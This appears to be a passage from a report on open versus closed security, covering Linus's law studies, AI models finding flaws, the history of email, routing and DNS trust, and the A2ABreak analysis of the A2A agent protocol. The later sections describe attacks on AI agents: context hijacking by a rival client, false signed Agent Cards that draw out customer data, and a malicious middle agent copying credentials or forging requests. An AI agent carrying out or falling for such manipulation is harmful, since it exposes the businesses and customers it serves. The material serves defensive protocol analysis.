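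ETSI replied that export rules had determined the strength of the encryption. If so, the designers knew about the weakness and the customers didn't, so further review inside ETSI would not have helped a buyer who assumed that an 80-bit key gave 80 bits of security. Secrecy may have kept some criminals away from TEA1 for years, but it also prevented sceptical users, for whose sake Saltzer and Schroeder wanted open designs, from checking the algorithm. ETSI decided later in 2023 to publish the algorithms.

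### Why the cases can't settle the question

| | In use from | Flaw found | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | During drafting | Before adoption |
| OAuth 2.0 | 2012 | 2016 | Fixes proposed in 2016, collected in RFC 9700 in 2025 |
| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | March 2012 | March 2014 | April 2014, with 3.1% of popular encrypted sites still vulnerable in June |
| xz Utils 5.6.0 | February 2024 | March 2024 | Withdrawn within days |
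| WEP | 1997 | 2000–2001 | Replacements in 2003 and 2004 |
| TETRA (TEA1) | 1990s | 2021, public in 2023 | New ciphers, which each operator must adopt |

The table is weak evidence for openness, even though the secret cipher has by far the longest delay, because people remember these cases for being extreme. Hardly anyone writes the history of an open library in which a reviewer found an ordinary bug after four months, or of a secret protocol that never failed.

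Flaws in closed systems are also harder to see, and those a vendor repairs quietly never enter the public record. If an open system and a closed one each have 100 serious flaws, and outsiders eventually find 80 in the open system and 20 in the closed one, the open system will look four times worse although the two are equally flawed. Comparing how long flaws go undiscovered can instead make the closed system look worse, because its flaws may come to light only after somebody takes a radio apart.

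The systems differ in much more than openness. The designers of TLS 1.3 had two decades of attacks on earlier versions to learn from, and many academics wanted to work on the protocol. WEP had to run on slow, cheap hardware. TLS 1.3 might have turned out nearly as well if it had received the same expert analysis in private. A fair comparison would use similar systems, such as Anderson's split programs, chosen before anyone knew how secure they would turn out to be.

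These cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for proving them. Heartbleed shows that a simple, serious flaw can remain in public code for two years, and TETRA shows that secrecy does not keep a weak cipher hidden forever.

### Tests of Linus's law

Some researchers have collected every reported flaw in a system instead of picking famous cases. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an open source operating system whose developers put security first. They took 140 flaws reported between 1998 and 2005 and searched old versions of the code to find when each was introduced. Eighty-seven were already in the first of the fifteen releases they examined.

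Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the data gave about one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end, and implied that people had found roughly two-thirds of the original flaws. This supports the idea, which Rescorla had doubted, that review uses up the supply of flaws. But review was slow, and half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface in a system its developers had already audited thoroughly.

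The number of reported flaws can also fall because people stop looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that flaw reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean fewer flaws or fewer people working on them.

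Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws from the Firefox browser. The density of known flaws fell over time in both, but new code was not consistently safer than old code, so most of the improvement came from fixing existing code. The median flaw lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox, and a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than seven years. These figures may be too low, because the team usually had several possible starting dates for a flaw and used the latest.

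Comparing the two programs helps test Linus's law. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's flaws were shorter-lived partly because it has a much larger developer community and releases test versions. Yet over each program's first nine years, Firefox had nearly ten times as many known flaws per line of code. A large community can find flaws faster and still have many more to find. However, the two programs do such different jobs that community size may explain little of the gap.

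Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested Linus's law more directly. They used change records for the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to identify who had edited each file, then compared those records with the files where people later found security flaws. In his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely repeated the test with more data and added the PHP programming language and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

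In the kernel data, 44.4% of files that nine or more developers had changed contained a known flaw, compared with 2.9% of the rest. This appears to contradict Linus's law. Files shared by groups of developers who otherwise worked apart were also more likely to contain flaws. That result fits the law better, and suggests that it helps when people who share code also work together elsewhere.

The 44.4% figure should be interpreted with care. The heavily edited files contained only 9.5% of the kernel's known vulnerable files, or about 27 out of 284. Vulnerable files had also gone through more than three times as many changes as the others on average, so the number of developers may partly reflect how busy or difficult a file was. Editing a file is also different from reviewing it, so the number of editors doesn't show how many people read the file carefully. The study gives a project good reason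 to inspect its busiest files first, but it provides little evidence about what happens when more outsiders read a specification.

### AI reviewers

Heartbleed survived because too few people read the code, and AI models have made reading code much less work. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity and had already fixed most of the 22 in a new release. Firefox is a favourable case, because it has paid security staff and updates itself on users' machines. Many open source projects have only one or two volunteers. If such a project could resolve ten reports a month but received thirty from AI tools, after a year it would have 240 unresolved reports, each describing a flaw that someone else could also find with a model.

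There is some evidence that different searchers now find the same flaws. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified the code patterns behind four of the six flaws that dnsmasq, a small open source networking program, fixed in one release. That is an overlap of two in three, compared with Ozment's 1 in 13 among Microsoft flaws. If criminals rediscovered flaws at that rate, reporting would be the better choice under Rescorla's inequality whenever secret attacks did more than half as much harm as public ones. Six flaws are a tiny sample, and the overlap was between people trying to fix the program. Still, we should expect more overlap when everyone searches with similar models.

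The same tools help attackers. In August 2026, technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter predicting that AI models would carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's appeal to use "the defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. Companies that rely on closed code may have less time than they think, because hiding the source slows attackers down less if a model can work out what a program does without it. Anderson's λ, the factor by which secrecy makes flaws harder to find, would then move closer to 1.

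AI models have also started to find weaknesses in the mathematics that protocols rely on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found in July using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, so HAWK received an early warning, as TLS 1.3 did during drafting.

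Outsiders could check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES attack. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem is the right one, and the post argues that human attention is often more necessary than ever.

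On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses that affect deployed systems. In recent months, researchers at each company had independently discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the internet's cryptography is weaker than people had believed. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The companies told the US government first. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

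This counts seriously against the strong form of the review claim. Cryptographers have been able to study the internet's main algorithms for many years, and breaking one would have made them famous, yet nobody had published these weaknesses. Two companies found them within months of each other, which also suggests a high rate of rediscovery. A third could do the same, and the statement warns that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

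Withholding the method makes more sense here than it would have for Heartbleed. OpenSSL could not publish its repair without showing attackers where the error was, but the replacement standards here already exist, so companies can switch to them without learning how the old algorithms fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch, which was several years away, to the first half of 2027. However, outsiders can't test the findings as they could test the HAWK attack, and companies that don't know which algorithms are weak will find it hard to decide which systems to move first.

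## How open networks dealt with impersonation and misplaced trust

Heartbleed and the OAuth attacks involved mistakes in systems that tried to verify something, whereas email, internet routing and the domain name system began with no verification. Any computer could state its identity or which addresses it was responsible for, and other computers accepted the claim without proof. This was a reasonable choice in the 1980s, when the internet mostly connected universities, laboratories and contractors. Replacing that trust with proof has taken decades, and most of the work is unfinished.

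### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. It infected the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use, but it destroyed no files. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, though that figure began as a guess.

The worm spread partly through trust between machines. Unix let an administrator list other computers whose users could log in without a password. From each machine it infected, the worm tried others that were likely to trust that machine, and it also guessed users' passwords. A carefully run machine could therefore be infected if it trusted a carelessly run one.

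The worm also used two flaws in common software. The first was in the "finger" service, which reported who was logged in. The worm sent it 536 bytes when it had room for only 512, and the excess made the computer run the worm's own code. The second was in Sendmail, the most common mail program, whose debugging mode let a sender put a command where the recipient's address should go. The mail server then ran the message instead of delivering it. The worm could run only on two families of computer with Berkeley's version of Unix or a close relative, so other machines were not infected, much as Geer's monoculture argument predicts.

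Programmers at Berkeley had the source code and emailed fixes within a day, although some sites had disconnected from the network and missed them. The US defence research agency funded CERT/CC, the disclosure coordinator, later that month. Passwordless trust between machines lasted longer, and its main replacement, the encrypted login program SSH, arrived in 1995.

### Email

The email protocol of 1982 lets the sending computer put anything in the "From" line. A criminal could use this to send the furniture maker an invoice that appears to come from its haulier. Spammers and fraudsters were exploiting the flaw widely by the 1990s, and the repair came in parts.

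With SPF, published in 2006, a haulier lists the servers that may send its email. But SPF checks a return address that most recipients never see, so a criminal impersonating the haulier can put his own domain there and pass. With DKIM, from 2007, the sender's server signs each message, but the criminal can sign with his own domain too. DMARC, which a group of companies introduced in 2012, closes this gap by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the visible "From" line. The haulier also publishes a policy for messages that fail, in which it can ask receivers to do nothing, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

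All of this was optional. EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis* notes that the 2015 DMARC specification was only informational, and *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that DMARC did not reach the IETF's Standards Track until 20 May 2026.

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. From February 2024, anyone who sent 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail had to meet stricter rules, which included publishing a DMARC record. Yahoo adopted similar rules at the same time and Microsoft followed in May 2025, according to Red Sift, which sells email security. Google first returned temporary errors on a small share of the mail that broke its rules, then began rejecting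 some of it in April 2024 and stepped up rejections in November 2025, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*.

More domains also published DMARC records. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records on 52.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains, up from 29.1% in 2023, but only 22.9% of the domains had a policy for receivers to quarantine or reject forgeries. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found a similar pattern among the top million domains in July 2026. Of the 458,467 domains with a record, 46.9% fully enforced it. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, requests neither action against forgeries nor reports of them.

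Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules led more domains to publish records but did not increase enforcement. That may be slightly harsh, because the share of records that enforce held steady as the number of records grew, so more domains now enforce. But he is right about the incentive, since the rules required a record and many owners supplied the weakest one that would pass. A criminal who forges one invoice a week is also far below the bulk threshold, so a haulier with a do-nothing policy remains fairly easy to imitate.

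Owners have reason to hesitate over a strict policy. It can block their own mail if they have forgotten to include a newsletter service, and mailing lists often break the signatures. These problems affect small operators most. In Berezin's data, the share of domains with mail that ran their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in 2026, while Google and Microsoft now receive mail for 38.6%. The decline began long before the sender rules, so the rules can't be its main cause. But the shift to large providers helps explain why the rules worked, because few senders can do without reaching Gmail users.

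### Routing

The internet consists of about 80,000 separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. The protocol for this, BGP, does not check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces. When two announcements overlap, routers use the one that covers the smaller block.

On 24 February 2008, while trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan, Pakistan Telecom announced a block of 256 addresses that included YouTube's website. YouTube had been announcing them as part of a block of 1,024. Pakistan Telecom's provider in Hong Kong, PCCW, passed the announcement on. According to *YouTube Hijacking*, a report by the European address registry RIPE NCC, the announcement reached its full spread within two minutes. YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same 256 addresses, and later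 announced them as two smaller blocks of 128, which routers preferred. PCCW withdrew the false routes after a little over two hours.

CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* called the underlying problem "transitive trust". PCCW could have limited which addresses it accepted from its customer, and every network further away relied on PCCW to have done so. Renesys' *Pakistan Telecom Hijacks YouTube* (2008) lists similar earlier incidents in 1997, 2005 and 2006.

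The main repair, RPKI, has been available from address registries since 2011. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network allowed to announce it, and other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record. Signing has gone well. On 5 December 2026, 774,585 of 1,089,146 IPv4 routes (71%) had a valid signed origin, according to a weekly routing report on RIPE NCC's mailing list, up from 58% a year earlier (APNIC, *Weekly Global IPv4 Routing Table Report*, 2025). China accounts for perhaps a third of the increase. Its national registry published records for the big Chinese carriers, and coverage there rose from 4% to 81% in under four months, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*.

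Networks have been slower to reject false routes than to sign records. APNIC Blog's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that signing a record carries little risk, while filtering may drop legitimate traffic. In *RoVista+*, Chung (2026) measured filtering by announcing his own addresses, then showing selected checking servers a signed record that contradicted the announcement. Networks that relied on those servers and enforced the result could no longer reach his addresses. Of 21,827 networks, 2,942 were protected, and only 1,127 of those filtered routes themselves.

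A few networks carry much of the world's traffic. Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, reported that all but one of the largest carriers, those that pay nobody else for transit, were rejecting false routes. Kentik finds that such routes now rarely reach more than a third of the internet. A small network that connects through a big carrier that filters gets this protection without doing anything, but loses it if it moves to a carrier that doesn't.

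The repair has also created new ways to fail. In January 2024, an attacker logged in to Orange España's registry account with the leaked password "ripeadmin" and changed its signed records, which made other networks reject Orange's genuine routes. One of those routes fell to less than 20% of its normal reach. Madory points out that the attack worked only because so many networks now enforce the records. A mistake in a new record took all of North Korea offline.

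RPKI in this form also checks only the network at the end of a route. An attacker can put the rightful network's number there and insert himself further along the route. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* lists this forgery among the attacks that still pass. A newer kind of record that lists a network's legitimate providers would catch many of these forgeries, but only about 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026, according to APNIC Blog's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

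### Names

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. An internet provider's server, called a resolver, looks up the answer and stores a copy for its customers. In the original design, the resolver accepted the first reply that carried the right 16-bit number. An attacker who guessed the number and answered first could make the resolver store a false address, which would send its users to the wrong site. Researchers had demonstrated this "cache poisoning" by the early 1990s, according to the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *DNSSEC History Project*.

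The risk of forged DNS replies seemed tolerable because an attacker got few attempts. Suppose he could send 100 forged replies before the real one arrived. With 65,536 possible numbers, he would succeed in about one attempt in 655. After each failure, the resolver would store the true answer, perhaps for a day, and he would have to wait for it to expire before trying again. At that rate, success would take nearly two years on average.

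In 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a way around the wait. The attacker requests names that don't exist, such as a1.example.com and a2.example.com. The resolver has no stored answer for these names, so each request starts a new race. The forged reply also directs the resolver to the attacker's server for future example.com lookups, so winning one race gives the attacker control over the resolver's answers for the whole domain. At ten races a second, the attack takes about a minute instead of two years.

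Kaminsky told the vendors about the DNS flaw privately. They met at Microsoft on 31 March 2008 and released patches together on 8 July. He planned to keep the details secret until 6 August, but DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, records that another researcher publicly guessed the flaw on 21 July and that a security company's blog confirmed it. Customers therefore had 13 days to install the patches before the details became public.

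The patch made resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port, which the forger must also guess. With about 64,000 possible ports, the attack that took a minute in the example would take 48 days of continuous effort. This made forgery much harder, but it did not prove that any answer was genuine. ISC, the maker of the most widely used DNS software, called DNSSEC the only full solution in *CVE-2008-1447* (2008).

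DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers, in a chain that starts at the root of the naming system. Engineers published a first version in 1997 and a workable one in 2005. CircleID's *The End of the Beginning for DNSSEC* (2010) says critics called it a solution in search of a problem until Kaminsky's attack. The root was signed on 15 July 2010, as IANA announced. Yet in 2025 only 7% of domains had a complete signed link to the root, and resolvers checked signatures for 36% of users' queries, according to APNIC Blog's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). CircleID explains that the figures differ so much because a provider can switch on checking for millions of people at once, but each domain owner has to arrange signing.

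The quick patch probably slowed the full repair by removing most of the urgency. Website encryption also gave visitors some protection from false addresses. A mistake in DNSSEC can take a domain offline until resolvers discard the faulty record, so an owner could easily decide that DNSSEC was riskier than the attacks it was meant to prevent.

More owners signed their domains with DNSSEC where doing so became cheaper or easier. About 60% of Dutch .nl domains had DNSSEC by 2023, partly because of financial incentives, and the share was above 50% for Czech, Norwegian and Swedish domains (CircleID, 2023). Several countries' registries now accept updated keys automatically. As of February 2026, the registry for .com, which has 42% of the world's domains, could not do this without approval from ICANN, which oversees the naming system. *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS)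 Automation* (Sheng and Thomassen) has since supplied the missing common rules for these automatic updates.

### DigiNotar

Web certificates included an identity check from the start, but it relied on too many certificate authorities being trustworthy. A certificate authority signs a statement that a key belongs to a website, and browsers accept these statements from any authority on their list. In 2011, almost nothing prevented an authority from signing certificates for websites that weren't its customers, so a small company in the Netherlands could sign one for Google's website.

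In June 2011, an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates vouching for the identity of websites. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered all of Google's sites. Someone able to intercept internet traffic in Iran used that certificate to pose as Google. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered it, nearly all of them Iranian. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not disclose the intrusion. The public found out in late August because an Iranian Gmail user saw a warning in Chrome. Google had built into Chrome a list of the authorities that could vouch for its sites, and DigiNotar was not on it.

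Neither Google nor the Gmail users had ever dealt with DigiNotar, and neither could have avoided the risk by choosing a better authority. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and the company went bankrupt within a month. Its customers, including much of the Dutch government, had to replace their certificates quickly. The long-term fix was to make authorities record certificates in public logs, which Chrome has required for all new certificates since 2018, seven years after the breach.

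### What made optional safeguards spread

| | In use from | Abuse | Repair available | Latest adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1982 | Widespread forgery by the 1990s | SPF 2006, DKIM 2007, DMARC 2012 | 52% of top domains have a DMARC record, 23% enforce it (2026) |
| Routing | 1989 | 1997, YouTube in 2008 | RPKI, 2011 | 71% of IPv4 routes signed (December 2026) |
| Names | 1983 | Shown by the early 1990s, Kaminsky in 2008 | DNSSEC, 2005, with a signed root in 2010 | 7% of domains signed, 36% of queries checked (2025) |
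| Web certificates | 1995 | DigiNotar, 2011 | Public logs, 2013 | Required by Chrome for all new certificates since 2018 |

Knowing about an attack did little by itself to get defenses adopted. Kaminsky's DNS attack was famous, yet 17 years later 93% of domains still lacked a complete signed link. Adoption was faster when a large operator refused unprotected traffic, as Google did with email, or when someone else did the work, as the Chinese registry did for its carriers.

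Encrypted websites had both advantages. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began offering the public free certificates in December 2015, which software installs and renews. Chrome began to label unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% to about 80% between 2015 and 2020. The two changes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

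Refusal works only if the operator can do without what it refuses. A resolver that refused every unsigned domain would cut its users off from most of the internet, so resolvers accept unsigned answers, and networks likewise accept routes that have no signed record. Google avoided this problem by requiring very little of email senders at first and raising the requirement as they complied.

People also tend to do only what the operator checks, which is how tens of thousands of domains ended up with the same useless DMARC record. If an agent marketplace required signed Agent Cards without checking who had signed them, it would probably collect many signatures that proved nothing.

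### Did the delay help?

These networks arguably succeeded because they postponed security. Anyone could set up a mail server in 1985 without buying a certificate or joining a registry, and each new server made email more useful to everyone else. X.400, a rival email standard from the international telecommunications bodies, specified signatures and encryption by 1988 and lost to the simpler system. Early security designs can also be wrong. The first version of DNSSEC needed so much coordination between domains and registries that engineers had to redesign it.

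X.400 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it was also expensive and complicated for reasons unrelated to security. We also mostly remember the open networks that survived. To show that deferring security checks caused their success, we would need to compare similar networks that differed mainly in when they added those checks, and there are hardly any.

The closest cases suggest that how easy a check is to adopt matters more than when it is introduced. SSH had encryption from its first release and still displaced older login programs, because it was free and no harder to use. QUIC, a transport protocol standardised in 2021, can't run unencrypted, and it spread quickly because companies such as Google controlled both popular websites and browsers. By contrast, almost nobody uses BGPsec. It requires networks to sign every step of a route, which demands more from routers and helps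 little until most networks join.

So the argument holds for checks that would have kept people out. In the 1980s those probably included most cryptography, which was slow, patented and subject to US export controls. The argument gives much less support to the designers of agent protocols, who could use free, well-tested signature software from the start. They still have to decide whose keys to trust, which is harder, and strict rules could exclude small developers just as strict mail filtering hurts people who run their own servers. A2A's identity checks are still partly optional, and the history of open networks gives little reason to expect most users to turn them on unprompted.

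### Where the comparison with agents fails

An agent may follow instructions in a message that a mail server would only relay. DMARC can show a furniture maker that an email really came from its haulier, and a person then reads the email and decides what to do. An agent may act on the same email within seconds, and a correctly identified haulier can still pass on a malicious instruction.

Routing and naming checks also work because there is a definite fact to check. A registry records who holds a block of addresses, so a router can compare an announcement with that record. No registry could show whether the haulier has a good reason to ask for a customer list today. Misplaced trust between agents can also be harder to undo. YouTube was back within hours once the false route had gone, but a company can't withdraw a customer list that its agent has already sent.

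The Morris worm is a closer match in this respect, because Sendmail's debugging mode let a mail server run commands contained in incoming mail. Administrators fixed this by turning the mode off, which users didn't need. The same fix doesn't work for agents, because they have to act on incoming text to do their job.

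## Security analyses of the agent protocol specifications

Unlike prompt injection, many weaknesses in agent protocols are gaps in the specifications, which a careful reader can find without running an agent. Three research teams have looked for such gaps. The most detailed analysis is A2ABreak, which Lotfi and colleagues published in September 2026, six months after A2A reached version 1.0.

### How A2ABreak works

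A protocol specification mixes definitions, advice and requirements in prose. It marks the rules with capitalised words, using MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option. A2ABreak uses language models to turn this prose into a state machine, which lists every state an interaction can be in and every event that moves it to another. For example, a task can move from "working" to "input required" when the agent needs an address. It then searches the state machine for routes to a bad outcome that no rule blocks.

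A2ABreak first uses a language model to read the specification twice, listing definitions the first time and rules the second. It then merges the two lists and checks each entry against the original text, which leaves 929 statements. Only 283 of these describe a state or a change of state, and the others mostly specify which fields a message must contain. A2ABreak uses the 283 statements to build a small state machine for each of the six stages of an A2A interaction, then joins the machines and removes duplicates. The combined state machine has 37 states and 76 transitions. People check the output between the main steps to catch any rules that the language model has invented.

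Five searches of this model produced 17 candidate flaws. An automated step tried to refute each one and rejected only one. Three of the researchers compared the other 16 with the specification and confirmed 11. One was a duplicate, and four were wrong because an existing rule already prevented the attack. The reported precision of 73.3% is the 11 confirmed flaws divided by the 15 distinct candidates the researchers reviewed.

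The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that the system found. With a precision of 73.3%, that score implies a recall of 100%. The team had no independent list of A2A's flaws, so this recall can only refer to flaws among A2ABreak's own candidates, and the number of other flaws it missed is unknown.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested the first part of the system on 14 older protocols for which experts had drawn state machines. It recovered 104 of 108 states and 210 of 297 transitions. It also produced hundreds of transitions that the experts had not drawn, partly because their diagrams leave out minor behaviour. Because it missed about three in ten of the experts' transitions, there is reason to expect that A2ABreak overlooked some flaws in A2A too.

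One complete run cost $40.97 in model fees, including $6.30 for a single search and check. Reviewing a finding by hand took about 15 minutes or less. By comparison, an earlier project on mobile phone protocols needed roughly 2,800 hours of expert annotation.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks. It proposed nine over two runs, and all failed, mostly because the specification already prohibited a step in the attack. This suggests that the state machine helps, although two runs of one model are a small test.

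### The full-compliance test

A2ABreak assumes that everyone follows every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards, so a maintainer can't answer a finding by saying that owners should sign their cards. The attacker follows the rules too, logging in properly and sending only valid messages, and can't break encryption. A gap counts as a flaw only if it defeats a security goal stated in the specification and no rule at any level prevents the attack.

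Real networks are likely to have more problems than the list includes, because many owners will leave optional safeguards off. In another respect the test is harsh on A2A, because Lotfi and colleagues generally treat anything the specification leaves to developers as a missing rule rather than a deliberate choice. A maintainer could fairly object that a protocol should not settle everything. How long a paused task may wait, for example, depends on the business.

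The eleven confirmed flaws fall into four of the six stages:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody vouches for an agent's claimed skills; the rules on whose signing key to trust have a gap |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's conversation |
| Doing the work | Updates can continue after a client loses access; pieces of an output lack an integrity check; conditions can change between a check and the action that relies on it; notifications can go to an unverified address |
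| Pausing for input or permission | A permission can grow beyond what the task needs; identity disappears between agents; agents can wait for each other in a circle; a paused task can wait forever |

### Conversations without an owner

A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, so that an agent can remember earlier exchanges. Suppose the furniture maker has spent a week discussing rates and customer addresses with the haulier's agent in context X. A rival firm also uses this haulier and has its own valid login. It sends the agent a message that includes the identifier for context X but no task identifier, and asks for a summary of the agreed rates.

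Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol allows a client to start a new task in an existing context in this way. The haulier's agent must reject a task and a context that don't match, but the rival has not named a task, so the agent has nothing to compare with the context. It creates a new task and may answer using the furniture maker's history. The rival can also add a false message, for example that deliveries now go to a different warehouse, and this could affect what the agent later tells the furniture maker.

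The rival must first learn the identifier, which is hard if it is long and random, but it could appear in a log. The specification does have a general rule that servers must refuse clients who lack the required permission. However, it doesn't say what permission a context requires, though it explicitly limits each client to the tasks it may access.

To fix this, Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record which login created each context and reject everyone else, unless the owner has agreed to share it. The haulier could do this without waiting for anyone else to change their software.

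The paper describes all eleven flaws as new, but a developer had already found this one in code. By May 2026, amit-raut had proposed a fix for A2A's official Python kit in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, rating the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. The proposal also covered a flaw rated 9.1, in which the kit used the address in an Agent Card without checking it. A malicious card could therefore direct an agent's requests to machines inside the agent owner's network. The maintainers had not yet accepted the proposal that month.

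Some operators add their own protections. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, attaches a session identifier to requests for the A2A agents it hosts to keep sessions separate. In agent networks from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, each broker generates its own context identifiers for the requests it receives, according to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*. Whether these measures stop the rival depends on whether the operator also ties each session or context to a login, but they show that a gap in the specification need not be exploitable everywhere.

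### Why a signed Agent Card can still be false

An Agent Card describes each skill with a few pieces of unchecked text, such as a name, a description and some tags.

An attacker could register a domain, set up an agent there, and write a card offering customs clearance for furniture, signed with a key the attacker created. The furniture maker's agent would find the signature valid, because signing software does not check whether a card is true. The agent would then send the customer's name, address and invoice to the attacker, who would copy them and return an invented clearance certificate. Every message would follow A2A's rules, so no error would appear, and the furniture maker's agent might pass the false certificate on to others.

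The signature would have exposed an altered copy of a well-known customs broker's card, but it does not protect against someone who lies under their own name. It also does not show whether a broker is honest, because one with a truthful card and a real licence could still sell the customer's details. Even the protection against altered cards depends on where the client gets the signing key. A card can include a web address for its own key, and if the client trusts that address, an attacker can supply both the signature and the key used to check it.

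Lotfi and colleagues propose attestations, which are statements signed by a third party that an agent has a particular skill for a fixed period. A customs authority might sign them for brokers. The furniture maker would choose in advance which authorities to trust and would ignore any key address in the card. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) similarly proposes digital credentials that independent bodies issue for qualifications and regulatory status.

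Attestation would make it harder for an agent to invent a qualification, but Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover what the agent does once it has the job. Attestation also requires trust in new parties, any of which could fail as DigiNotar did.

### Who is asking for the credential?

Because an A2A login covers only one hop, the later agents in a delegation chain don't learn who started the job.

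Suppose a manager at the furniture maker asks the firm's agent, A, to ship an order abroad. A gives the job to the haulier's agent, B, which an attacker controls. B passes the customs paperwork to a broker's agent, C. C needs access to the furniture maker's customs account to file the paperwork, so it pauses the task and asks for authorization. The request travels back through B and A to the manager.

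| Party | What it knows | What A2A does not tell it |
|---|---|---|
| C, the broker's agent | B gave it the job, and it needs access to a customs account | Who B is working for |
| B, the haulier's agent | A gave it the job, and C wants access | Who gave A the job |
| A, the furniture maker's agent | The manager wants the order shipped, and B has returned a request for access | Which agent wants the access |
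| The manager | A has asked for access to the customs account | Which agent made the request, and how many lie in between |
| The customs account provider | The manager wants a credential | Which agent will use it, and for what job |

All the logins in this chain are valid. The manager obtains the credential outside A2A, as the protocol intends, and the provider sees a genuine customer making an ordinary request. If the credential then travels down the chain, B can keep a copy before passing it to C and use the customs account again later. B could also send A a request that C never made, and the protocol gives A no way to tell the difference. A2A has a rule on protecting credentials, but agents can't fully apply it in a chain because the protocol never identifies which agent should receive the credential.

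An agent can do more damage if its credential allows more than its task requires. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open source project on agent infrastructure, warns that an agent with a broad credential can authenticate perfectly and still "reach far past anything it needs".

### Delegation tokens

To repair the chain, Lotfi and colleagues propose that each authorization request carry a signed token naming the person who started the job and every agent involved since. The manager would then see that the request came from C through B. They would also restrict the credential so that it works only at the customs account and only for whoever holds C's private key, which would make B's copy useless.

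The researchers built formal models of the context, skill and identity flaws and used software to search them for attacks. The software found an attack in each model with A2A's current protections in place, and adding the proposed repair removed it. As with the earlier OAuth 2.0 analysis, the results cover only what the models include.

Engineers are already working on tokens of this kind for OAuth, which many A2A agents use. An existing extension can list the agents in a chain, but *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the list does not record the limits that applied at each step, and that the authorization server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. In *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), an earlier copy of the draft, the delegating agent proposes limits for the next agent, and the authorization server checks them,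 signs them and includes the signed record in the access token. The furniture maker's agent could use this to record that B may book a lorry but may not request access to the customs account.

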